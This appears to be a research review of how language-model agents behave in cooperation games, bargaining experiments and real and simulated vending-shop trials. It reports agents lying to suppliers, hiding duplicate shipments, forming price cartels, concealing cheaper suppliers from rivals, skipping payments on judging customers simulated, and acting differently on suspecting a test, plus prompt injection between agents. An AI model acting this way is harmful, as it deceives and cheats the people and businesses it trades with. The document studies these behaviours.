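Models may also recognize the prisoner's dilemma and recall advice about it. The models in *CoopEval* performed best in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this could be because it is simple or appears so often in training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorized answers less useful in their tournaments. But in one of its explanations, Gemini named tit for tat and praised the strategy's record in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

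When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the four outcomes, the models usually filled in the standard textbook numbers and then calculated as before. This is a more direct sign that they recognized the game. An agent that does this may be acting on what it has read about players of the prisoner's dilemma, which could differ from what it assumes about people buying vans.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in the partner. When prompts described how different the players were instead of giving the equivalent similarity, such as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Claude defected at every level and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

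*More at Stake* (2026) found that both language and the size of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. When the payoffs were larger, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona.

The set-up as a whole can greatly affect how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time when it answered without reasoning first. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and, strangely, 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. Affonso labelled the two choices with arbitrary letters that changed from game to game, so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't influence the models, but the payoffs could still have revealed which game it was. Affonso also planned versions with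 cover stories but did not run them at scale. Those versions would be closer to a real sale, where nobody tells the agent that it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

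## Language models in bargaining experiments

To take advantage of a counterparty, a bargaining agent has to learn something useful about it, such as how badly it wants the deal, and then use that knowledge to get better terms. Language models are often better at learning about a counterparty than at profiting from what they learn, though training and the rules of the negotiation can change this. Agents have already bargained over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, they struck 186 deals for the company's employees. In simulated sales, researchers can set each side's true limits and determine exactly who gained.

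### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and color, and each agent had its own private weights for them. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a list of the other's priorities, each labeled critical, important or flexible. In the table, a score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means the agent's ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

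| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities scored slightly lower than sellers that didn't, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The buyers facing these informed sellers scored higher, which probably isn't chance. Buyers that knew the seller's priorities gained almost nothing from knowing them.

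The agents had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's main priorities were more than 70% accurate. This accuracy partly reflects the agents' ability to repeat what was in their prompts, but even agents without a list guessed better than chance.

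The language models had trouble making offers. Sellers tended to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return. Those that gave up their preferred vehicle model or interior got a price within $1,000 of what sellers who got their preference received. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then made each agent write down, before every offer, what it would concede and what it would demand in exchange. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals became no more efficient.

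### Knowing the other side's limit price

A limit price should be easier to exploit than a list of priorities, because it shows exactly how far the other side can go. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both agents named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes both agents knew both limit prices, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations under each condition.

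With all five models, when only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the available gain, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain roughly evenly.

The informed agents mostly misled the other side without telling outright lies, so honesty does not explain their weaker results. A language model acting as judge gave them average scores between 1.0 and 1.3 on the honesty scale from 0 to 4. The judge also rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting, yet they still did better than the informed agents.

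The likely reason is that uninformed agents made tougher opening offers. In one scenario, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice lies between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's lies between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the true limits are $1.80 and $2.60. A buyer that knows only the seller's range might open at $1.30, while a buyer that knows the seller's limit sees no point in offering less than $1.80. If the seller opens at $2.60 and both sides concede at the same pace, the uninformed buyer pays $1.95 and the informed one pays $2.20.

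Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. Informed agents made slightly softer opening offers and conceded more. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages between GPT-5.2 agents, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's barely changed. Much of the effect therefore came from the prices the agents proposed.

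An agent's assumption about what a counterparty might accept can therefore affect the price more than what the counterparty would actually accept does. The size of the effect may depend on the range, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test narrower or wider ranges. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't show the effect.

### Training an agent to use what it knows

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own share of the gain. They trained it as either a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy in the other role. The changes below are for negotiations in which the trained agent knew both limits and its counterparty didn't.

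| Trained role | Price shift in its favor, as a share of the available gain | Fall in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 45% | 0.35 |
| Seller | 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm | Up to 0.72 |

After training, the agents profited from their knowledge. One version of the trained seller went beyond hard bargaining and exploited buyers, pushing the average price above the buyer's limit so that buyers lost money on average. The training did not reward the agents for deception.

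Trained buyers relied on their messages, and their price advantage almost disappeared when they couldn't send any. Trained sellers relied on aggressive prices. Without messages, they kept their price advantage, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. Trained buyers also became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, so training for profit did not make them better at resisting deception.

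The practice partner never adapted, which made it easy to exploit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained both roles together, the agents closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the available gains.

### When exact information leads to harder demands

Newer models sometimes bargain harder when they know more, even without special training. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models. Each model traded with copies of itself, and every copy was told to maximize its own gain. In one version, agents knew only how the others ranked the goods, or how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost. In another, they also knew the exact values. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved.

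| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents trading two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

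When trading two goods, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had been missing good trades, and exact values helped them find better ones. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already finding nearly the best trades, so they had little to gain from exact values and used them to compete for larger shares.

An example with values from the experiment shows how this reduces the total. Suppose agent A has spare tires and wants batteries. A values a tire at 5 and a battery at 95, while agent B values a tire at 55 and a battery at 45. If they swap two tires for two batteries, A gains 180 and B gains 20. If B instead demands two tires for one battery and A accepts, B gains 65 and A gains 85, so the total falls from 200 to 150. B can make this demand with confidence only if it knows how much A wants a battery.

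GPT-6 Sol agents made more demands of this kind when they knew the exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make them, the average number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's share of the possible gain rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. This counts as hard bargaining rather than exploitation, because both agents knew the values and either could refuse.

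In the auctions, each agent submitted one price and couldn't revise it. If a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40, any price in between suits both. But if the buyer bids $50 and the seller asks $70, each hoping for most of the gain, they don't trade. Exact values led sellers on every model to set higher markups over their costs, and total gains fell for nine of the ten models. All six traders in each auction ran on the same model. An agent that expected the others to push as hard as it did would have had good reason to ask for less.

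False claims could also prevent a deal. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer accepted the claim in its reasoning but could not afford much more, so it made a final offer of 26. The seller refused that too, giving up a profit of 3.6.

### When knowledge pays

Part of the disagreement between these experiments comes from who can make the last offer. Erdogan and colleagues included sales with only two messages, an offer and a reply. When the seller made the offer, all ten models earned more as sellers if they alone knew both limits than if both sides knew only that some deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's knowledge left its earnings unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer facing an informed seller also didn't know that a deal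 was possible. Still, knowing both limits seems most valuable to an agent whose demand the other side can only accept or refuse. The agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment usually had further rounds in which to hold out.

The uninformed side's starting assumption matters too. In a separate set of auctions with four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to buyers only or to sellers only, and the informed side took a larger share. The uninformed agents knew the rankings but, unlike those in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, had no range of likely limits to encourage an extreme opening price. Varying the range within one set of rules could test this explanation.

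Cosentino and colleagues' priority lists were closer to Erdogan and colleagues' rankings than to exact values. A ranking helps agents find a deal that suits both, but it doesn't show how much the other side will concede. The two car traders' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both had lists, which fits this account. Information can also help more in complicated deals. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, exact values produced higher total gains than rankings for nine of the ten models.

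The gap between modeling a counterparty and exploiting it may occur mostly in language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models were more conservative. An agent that calculates its offers from explicit beliefs may therefore be more likely to act on a belief that its counterparties are weak.

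### What makes an agent exploitable

An agent can also do badly because of how it bargains, whatever the other side knows. In the Yale-led study *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Neither side knew the other's limit price. For 200 of the products, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal.

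OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it took 88.4% of the available gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, and 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. Sellers posted their first price before the buyer acted, and o3 opened at about three times its cost on average. It then lowered its price over several rounds, so a buyer that accepted early paid more. A policy can therefore treat weaker counterparties worse without any belief about who they are.

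Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining gain per round as a buyer, more than any other model. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues suggest training that rewards agreeable answers makes models poorly suited to negotiation.

Some agents accepted terms that their principals would have rejected. When o3 was the buyer and no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 faced itself, neither side made a losing deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buying agent that paid $900 for an iPhone although its user had hoped to spend $500. It also reports that weaker selling agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals.

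A model's capability only partly explains how well it bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analyzed 9,840 negotiations between an informed buyer and an uninformed seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability ranking was. How patient the prompt told each agent to be had the most influence on how the two sides split the gain, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), by contrast, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A principal may therefore be able to protect a weak agent with better instructions in some markets but not in others.

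Misplaced trust is another weakness. Anthropic tested it outside bargaining, with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally did better.

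Making agents more suspicious would not fully solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the better choice depended on facts that only one member knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. An agent that distrusted everyone would do badly at this task, and in trading it would turn down good offers.

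### Warmth and aggression in a mixed field

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a bargaining competition similar to Axelrod's tournaments. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other. The competition drew entrants from more than 40 countries and grew to over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Warm agents achieved better outcomes, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent that exploited every weakness to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end in deadlock.

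A ruthless prompt makes sense if most counterparties give in. The result suggests that too few did, though entrants may have favored toughness for reasons unrelated to the counterparties they expected. Entrants also chose their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may have been better at other parts of the task.

o3's success in the Yale tournament doesn't contradict this result. It opened with extreme prices, but as a seller it then conceded faster than any other model, and it closed 95.6% of the sales in which a deal was possible. An agent can be friendly in its messages and still ask for a high price. MIT Sloan also reports that prompt injection, which means writing text that the other agent's model mistakes for instructions, could be highly effective. An agent that is vulnerable to it is exploitable however well it bargains.

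### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave the same agent different descriptions of the population it would meet. Cosentino, Miceli-Barone, Erdogan and their colleagues changed what an agent knew about the one counterparty it faced. The MIT and Yale tournaments changed the actual counterparty, and Anthropic changed how often one source lied. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' price ranges are the closest to a belief about a population, but they cover only limit prices. Experiments with similarity scores also varied a belief, but only about mimicking counterparties.

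The sale of the van could provide a direct test. Suppose the dealer's agent makes a profit of $500 if it discloses the worn gearbox. If it hides the fault, it makes $2,000 from a buyer that doesn't inspect the van and nothing from a buyer that does, because that buyer walks away. If a share *e* of buyers don't inspect, hiding the fault earns an average of $2,000*e*, which is more than disclosure earns when *e* is above 25%.

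The researchers would tell the agent what share of buyers skip the inspection, varying it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They would keep everything else the same and record whether the agent discloses the fault before the buyer sends a message. An agent that cares only about profit should start hiding the fault at about 25%. If the researchers raise the profit from an honest sale to $1,000, the switch should move to 50%. An agent that discloses the fault even at 100% must have some other reason to be honest, such as concern for the buyer or a rule against deception. If an agent hides the fault even at 0%, it isn't using the description of the buyers.

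Some models might ignore the description when they set prices. *LLM Rationalis?* found that four language models made demands near the extremes of the possible range regardless of how strong their position was, while people adapted to the situation. The experiment should therefore record both the asking price and disclosure. Recording both would also separate hard bargaining from exploitation.

Varying the profit from an honest sale would also show what an agent assumes about buyers when nobody describes them. If the agent cares only about profit and stops hiding the fault when an honest sale earns $800, it is acting as if 40% of buyers don't inspect.

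Scripted buyers would let the researchers vary the actual population independently of what the agent is told. They could tell the agent that 60% of buyers skip the inspection when only 20% do, and count how many sales it loses before it begins to disclose the fault. They could also tell it 20% when the actual figure is 60%, to see whether it ever discovers the error.

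## Trials of AI agents in real and simulated markets

Trials in working markets are much less controlled than the van experiment. Over weeks or months, agents haggle over unusual items, receive emails from rivals and meet customers who try to trick them. These trials show behavior that short games don't, but so many conditions differ at once that it is hard to tell which assumption about a counterparty, if any, caused an agent's behavior.

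### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office for *Project Deal* and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agents' instructions. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene.

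Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged real goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the 186 deals totaled just over $4,000. They learned which market was real after filling in a survey.

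| Outcome | Effect of having an Opus agent instead of a Haiku agent |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | About two more per person |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

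Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. But these averages cover different items. For the same item, Anthropic estimates that a Haiku buyer paid only $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, so more than half of the difference probably isn't due to the buyer's model. The same-item estimates may also be too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals.

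### Skill or exploitation?

Most of this looks like hard bargaining, since both agents knew the price and either could refuse it. People rated the fairness of individual deals at almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

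However, people rated the deals without knowing that some agents ran on a weaker model. The bicycle's owner might have refused $38 if they had known that a better agent could get $65. If so, the sale comes close to exploitation, even if neither agent lied.

There is little sign that Opus charged more because it thought its counterparties were weak. Anthropic does not report telling the agents which model they faced. For one lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and competing buyers raised the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35. Of the $30 difference in final price, $20 was already there before any buyer replied. An Opus seller could still have noticed during a negotiation that a buyer was giving in easily, and pressed harder. Anthropic's price estimates can't show whether this happened, because Anthropic calculated them by assuming that a seller's model has the same effect whichever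 model the buyer uses.

Some of the instructions reflected assumptions about the other side. One employee wanted his agent to be nice because it would be trading with his coworkers, whom he would presumably see again. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect.

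Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more per item than other buyers, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The estimate is so imprecise that aggressive instructions could have saved buyers up to about $3 per item. That is more than the saving from using Opus, so the result doesn't show that instructions are unimportant. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

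In one deal, the agents did respond to being copies of the same model. A buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that it was Claude and that its user had let it choose a gift for itself. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". A single exchange can't show whether sharing a model affected the price.

### Project Swap

Anthropic designed *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, as a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agent had captured that person's tastes.

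The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They traded well with this limited knowledge, and most problems came from knowing too little about the people they represented. An agent can therefore get a poor result even if its assumptions about its counterparties are right.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Reruns keep the people and books the same, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one between separate markets. In these reruns, an agent's model mattered more than its instructions, which agrees with *Project Deal*. But changing the models on a trading floor also changes the counterparties that the other agents meet. Models can also differ in bargaining skill, values and assumptions about other agents all at once, so a difference in their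 results doesn't reveal which of these mattered.

Researchers could use the same method to test directly how an agent's assumptions about its counterparties affect its behavior. They could rerun a trading floor after changing only one sentence in the agent's instructions, for example to say that most of the other agents accept the first offer they get.

### The agent as the naive party

A weak agent in the employee markets faced other agents that were mostly polite, while the agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* faced people who tried to take advantage of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

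Employees persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes, then used them to get other prices reduced. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius may have believed whatever customers told it, or it may have been inclined to please them even when it had reason not to. Its discounts suggest the second. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, a more realistic view of its customers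 would not have been enough to protect it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to newer models and gave it better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

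Another agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A supervisor that shares a model with the agent it supervises may be fooled by the same stories.

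Anthropic says the shop did better in the second phase partly because its customers, Anthropic staff, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The improvement therefore reflects easier customers as well as a better agent, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

People who kept trying could still fool the agents. One employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole division had voted on what to name the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that another employee, Mihir, had won the job itself. Credulity seems to explain this better than eagerness to please. Both agents also welcomed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

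Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who were new to it and outside the company's control. They tested the arrangements from both phases. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a version with $1,000, a shopkeeping agent and a chief executive agent. Despite safeguards that had worked with bored Anthropic employees, the shopkeeper ruined the business, and PYMNTS reported that the determined journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

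### Suppliers in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run the office shop, also tests models in a simulated one. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

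Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even the honest ones bargain hard, so an agent that trusts every supplier will overpay.

The table combines balances and observations from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances are averages for models that ran a machine without competitors.

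| Model | Balance after one year | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied, and kept goods that it had not been charged for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied, and made hiding duplicate shipments its policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied about what other suppliers charged |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Asking for $1.00 would have been hard bargaining, but inventing a rival's price was closer to exploitation because the supplier might have held out for more if it had known the truth.

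GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so the instruction to maximize profit can't fully explain the other models' lies. The models may differ in how much they value honesty or in whether they expect suppliers to discover a lie, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

An honest agent can also be gullible. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that it found none of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models. But Opus 4.8 fell for scam suppliers and earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. According to a post on Backlist, Anthropic's safety documentation for the model lists weak resistance to adversarial agents. GPT-6 Astra's result, however, suggests that an agent can be honest with suppliers without being easy to cheat.

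All these agents are still bad at business by human standards. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. An agent that accepts bad terms may therefore have failed to look for better ones, regardless of what it believed about its supplier.

### Rivals on the same street

The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, places several agents' machines at one location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

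In an early arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus reasoned that it could profit from its rival's need and sold GPT-5.2 goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus had also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret, which left them with worse alternatives than they realized. The markups could pass for hard bargaining on their own, but not when combined with this concealment. Opus judged GPT-5.2 to be in a weak position from what it saw during the game, so the episode is weak evidence of what Opus assumed beforehand.

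Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a later game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents wrote to one another under human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which ones. All three paid $1.50 per drink, and Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

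A simple calculation shows why this was tempting. Suppose the machines sell 300 drinks a day in total, customers always choose the cheapest, and machines with equal prices share the sales. These are the possible daily profits for Sol:

| Prices | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14 and the others charge $2.15 | $192 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 |

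Sol gains $127 on the first day. If its rivals respond only by matching its price, it then loses $1 a day compared with keeping the agreement, so it would take 127 days to wipe out the gain. Matching the price is therefore a very weak punishment, and the rivals would have to cut their prices much further to deter cheating.

Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to their simulated management, on the grounds that undercutting was competitive rather than fraudulent. Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification, although it had broken the agreement first. Management never intervened in any dispute, so the agents could be punished only by one another.

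*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models misbehave more in the arena, where they compete with rivals, than when they run a machine alone. It points to competition, a way to communicate and weak oversight as explanations. The arena introduces all three together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. It also can't show whether the models expect worse conduct from rivals than from suppliers.

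Newer models have colluded less. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its four games and rejected it every time. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals than Opus 5 had, but its repeated refusals show that it had noticed the opportunity to collude. In Anthropic's pricing game, however, sellers with a private channel colluded.

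### Counterparties that may not exist

An agent in a simulation can also suspect that its counterparties aren't real. It then lacks two of the usual reasons to deal fairly, concern for the counterparty and fear of retaliation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It also lied and colluded, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easy the misconduct was to detect, not on how much harm it would do.

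The same suspicion can make an agent timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

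This is one of the few market trials in which an agent stated a belief about its counterparties as a whole. But Andon Labs didn't vary that belief, so it may not have caused the weak bargaining. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the suppliers were real businesses and others that the suppliers were simulated. For now, misconduct in a simulation and good behavior by an agent that thinks it is being tested are both uncertain evidence of how an agent would treat real people.

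### Agents with real customers

Andon Labs also runs vending machines that serve the public. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The company monitors the agents for deception and attempts to scam customers. This monitoring can catch misconduct toward real people but doesn't show what an agent assumed about the person it was serving.

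Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports a newer trial in which agents had far more freedom. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists only 12 sales across the 15 businesses, too few to compare how the models treated their customers. The rules also required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, so an agent that provided them may have been following the rules rather than protecting its reputation or caring about its customers.

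Firms that run shopping or procurement agents could learn much more from their own records, which may cover thousands of counterparties. They could check whether an agent offers worse terms to first-time customers than to regular ones, or to people than to other agents. No firm appears to have published such a comparison along with what its agents assumed about their counterparties.

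## Proposals for what developers should instill

Without such records, developers have little direct evidence about which assumptions make an agent trade fairly. They still have to choose which ones to instill, because an agent will assume something about its counterparties even if developers don't plan for it.

The table compares five options in a market where most trades repeat. The comparison is an inference from the theory and experiments, though some of the options overlap with published principles. An attacker here is a counterparty that cheats from the first trade, lies or tries to manipulate the agent.

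| What the developer instills | Naive party | Retaliator | Copy | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prior that matches real encounters | Cheats it if enough parties are naive | Cheats it too, if it can't tell the two apart | Both cheat | Defends itself |
| Extra weight on retaliators | Fair, except in one-off trades | Fair until the last known trade | Fair, except in one-off trades | Stops cooperating after one loss, but may give in to threats |
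| Extra weight on copies | Fair if the weight is large enough | Fair | Fair, but rival sellers may collude | May believe a false claim to be a copy |
| Caution across all plausible mixes | Fair unless testing looks safe | Usually fair | Usually fair | Defends itself |
| A rule against exploitation | Fair | Fair | Fair | Stops trading, but doesn't cheat in return |

### Why an accurate prior is not enough

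Suppose the dealer's agent knows that 60% of its buyers are exploitable, 30% use grim trigger and 10% are copies of itself. With the van payoffs and a 90% chance of another trade, these are the average earnings per relationship:

| Agent's policy | Agent earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 |
| Test once | 33.8 | 7.6 |
| Always hide | 35.2 | 3.7 |

The agent gains 5.2 per buyer by hiding every fault, while each buyer loses an average of 26.3. The agent's beliefs are correct, and its results will keep confirming them.

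Better information about buyers would leave the exploitable ones worse off. If the agent could recognize each buyer's type in advance, it could earn 42 by cheating the exploitable buyers and dealing fairly with everyone else.

An accurate prior is still useful, because an agent that overestimates the share of exploitable buyers will cheat even when cheating loses its principal money, and one that underestimates the number of scams will fall for them. A developer could therefore use an accurate prior for forecasting and rely on something other than that prior to govern how the agent treats people.

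### Extra weight on retaliators

A developer could instead make the agent expect more retaliation than it will meet. In the example, with copies still at 10%, the agent deals fairly if it expects fewer than about 46% of buyers to be exploitable and more than 44% to use grim trigger.

The agent also has to believe that retaliators are unforgiving. If it thinks they play tit for tat, testing each buyer once is profitable when at least 13% of buyers are exploitable. No belief about retaliation will make a purely profit-seeking agent disclose a fault in a one-off trade, because the buyer cannot respond.

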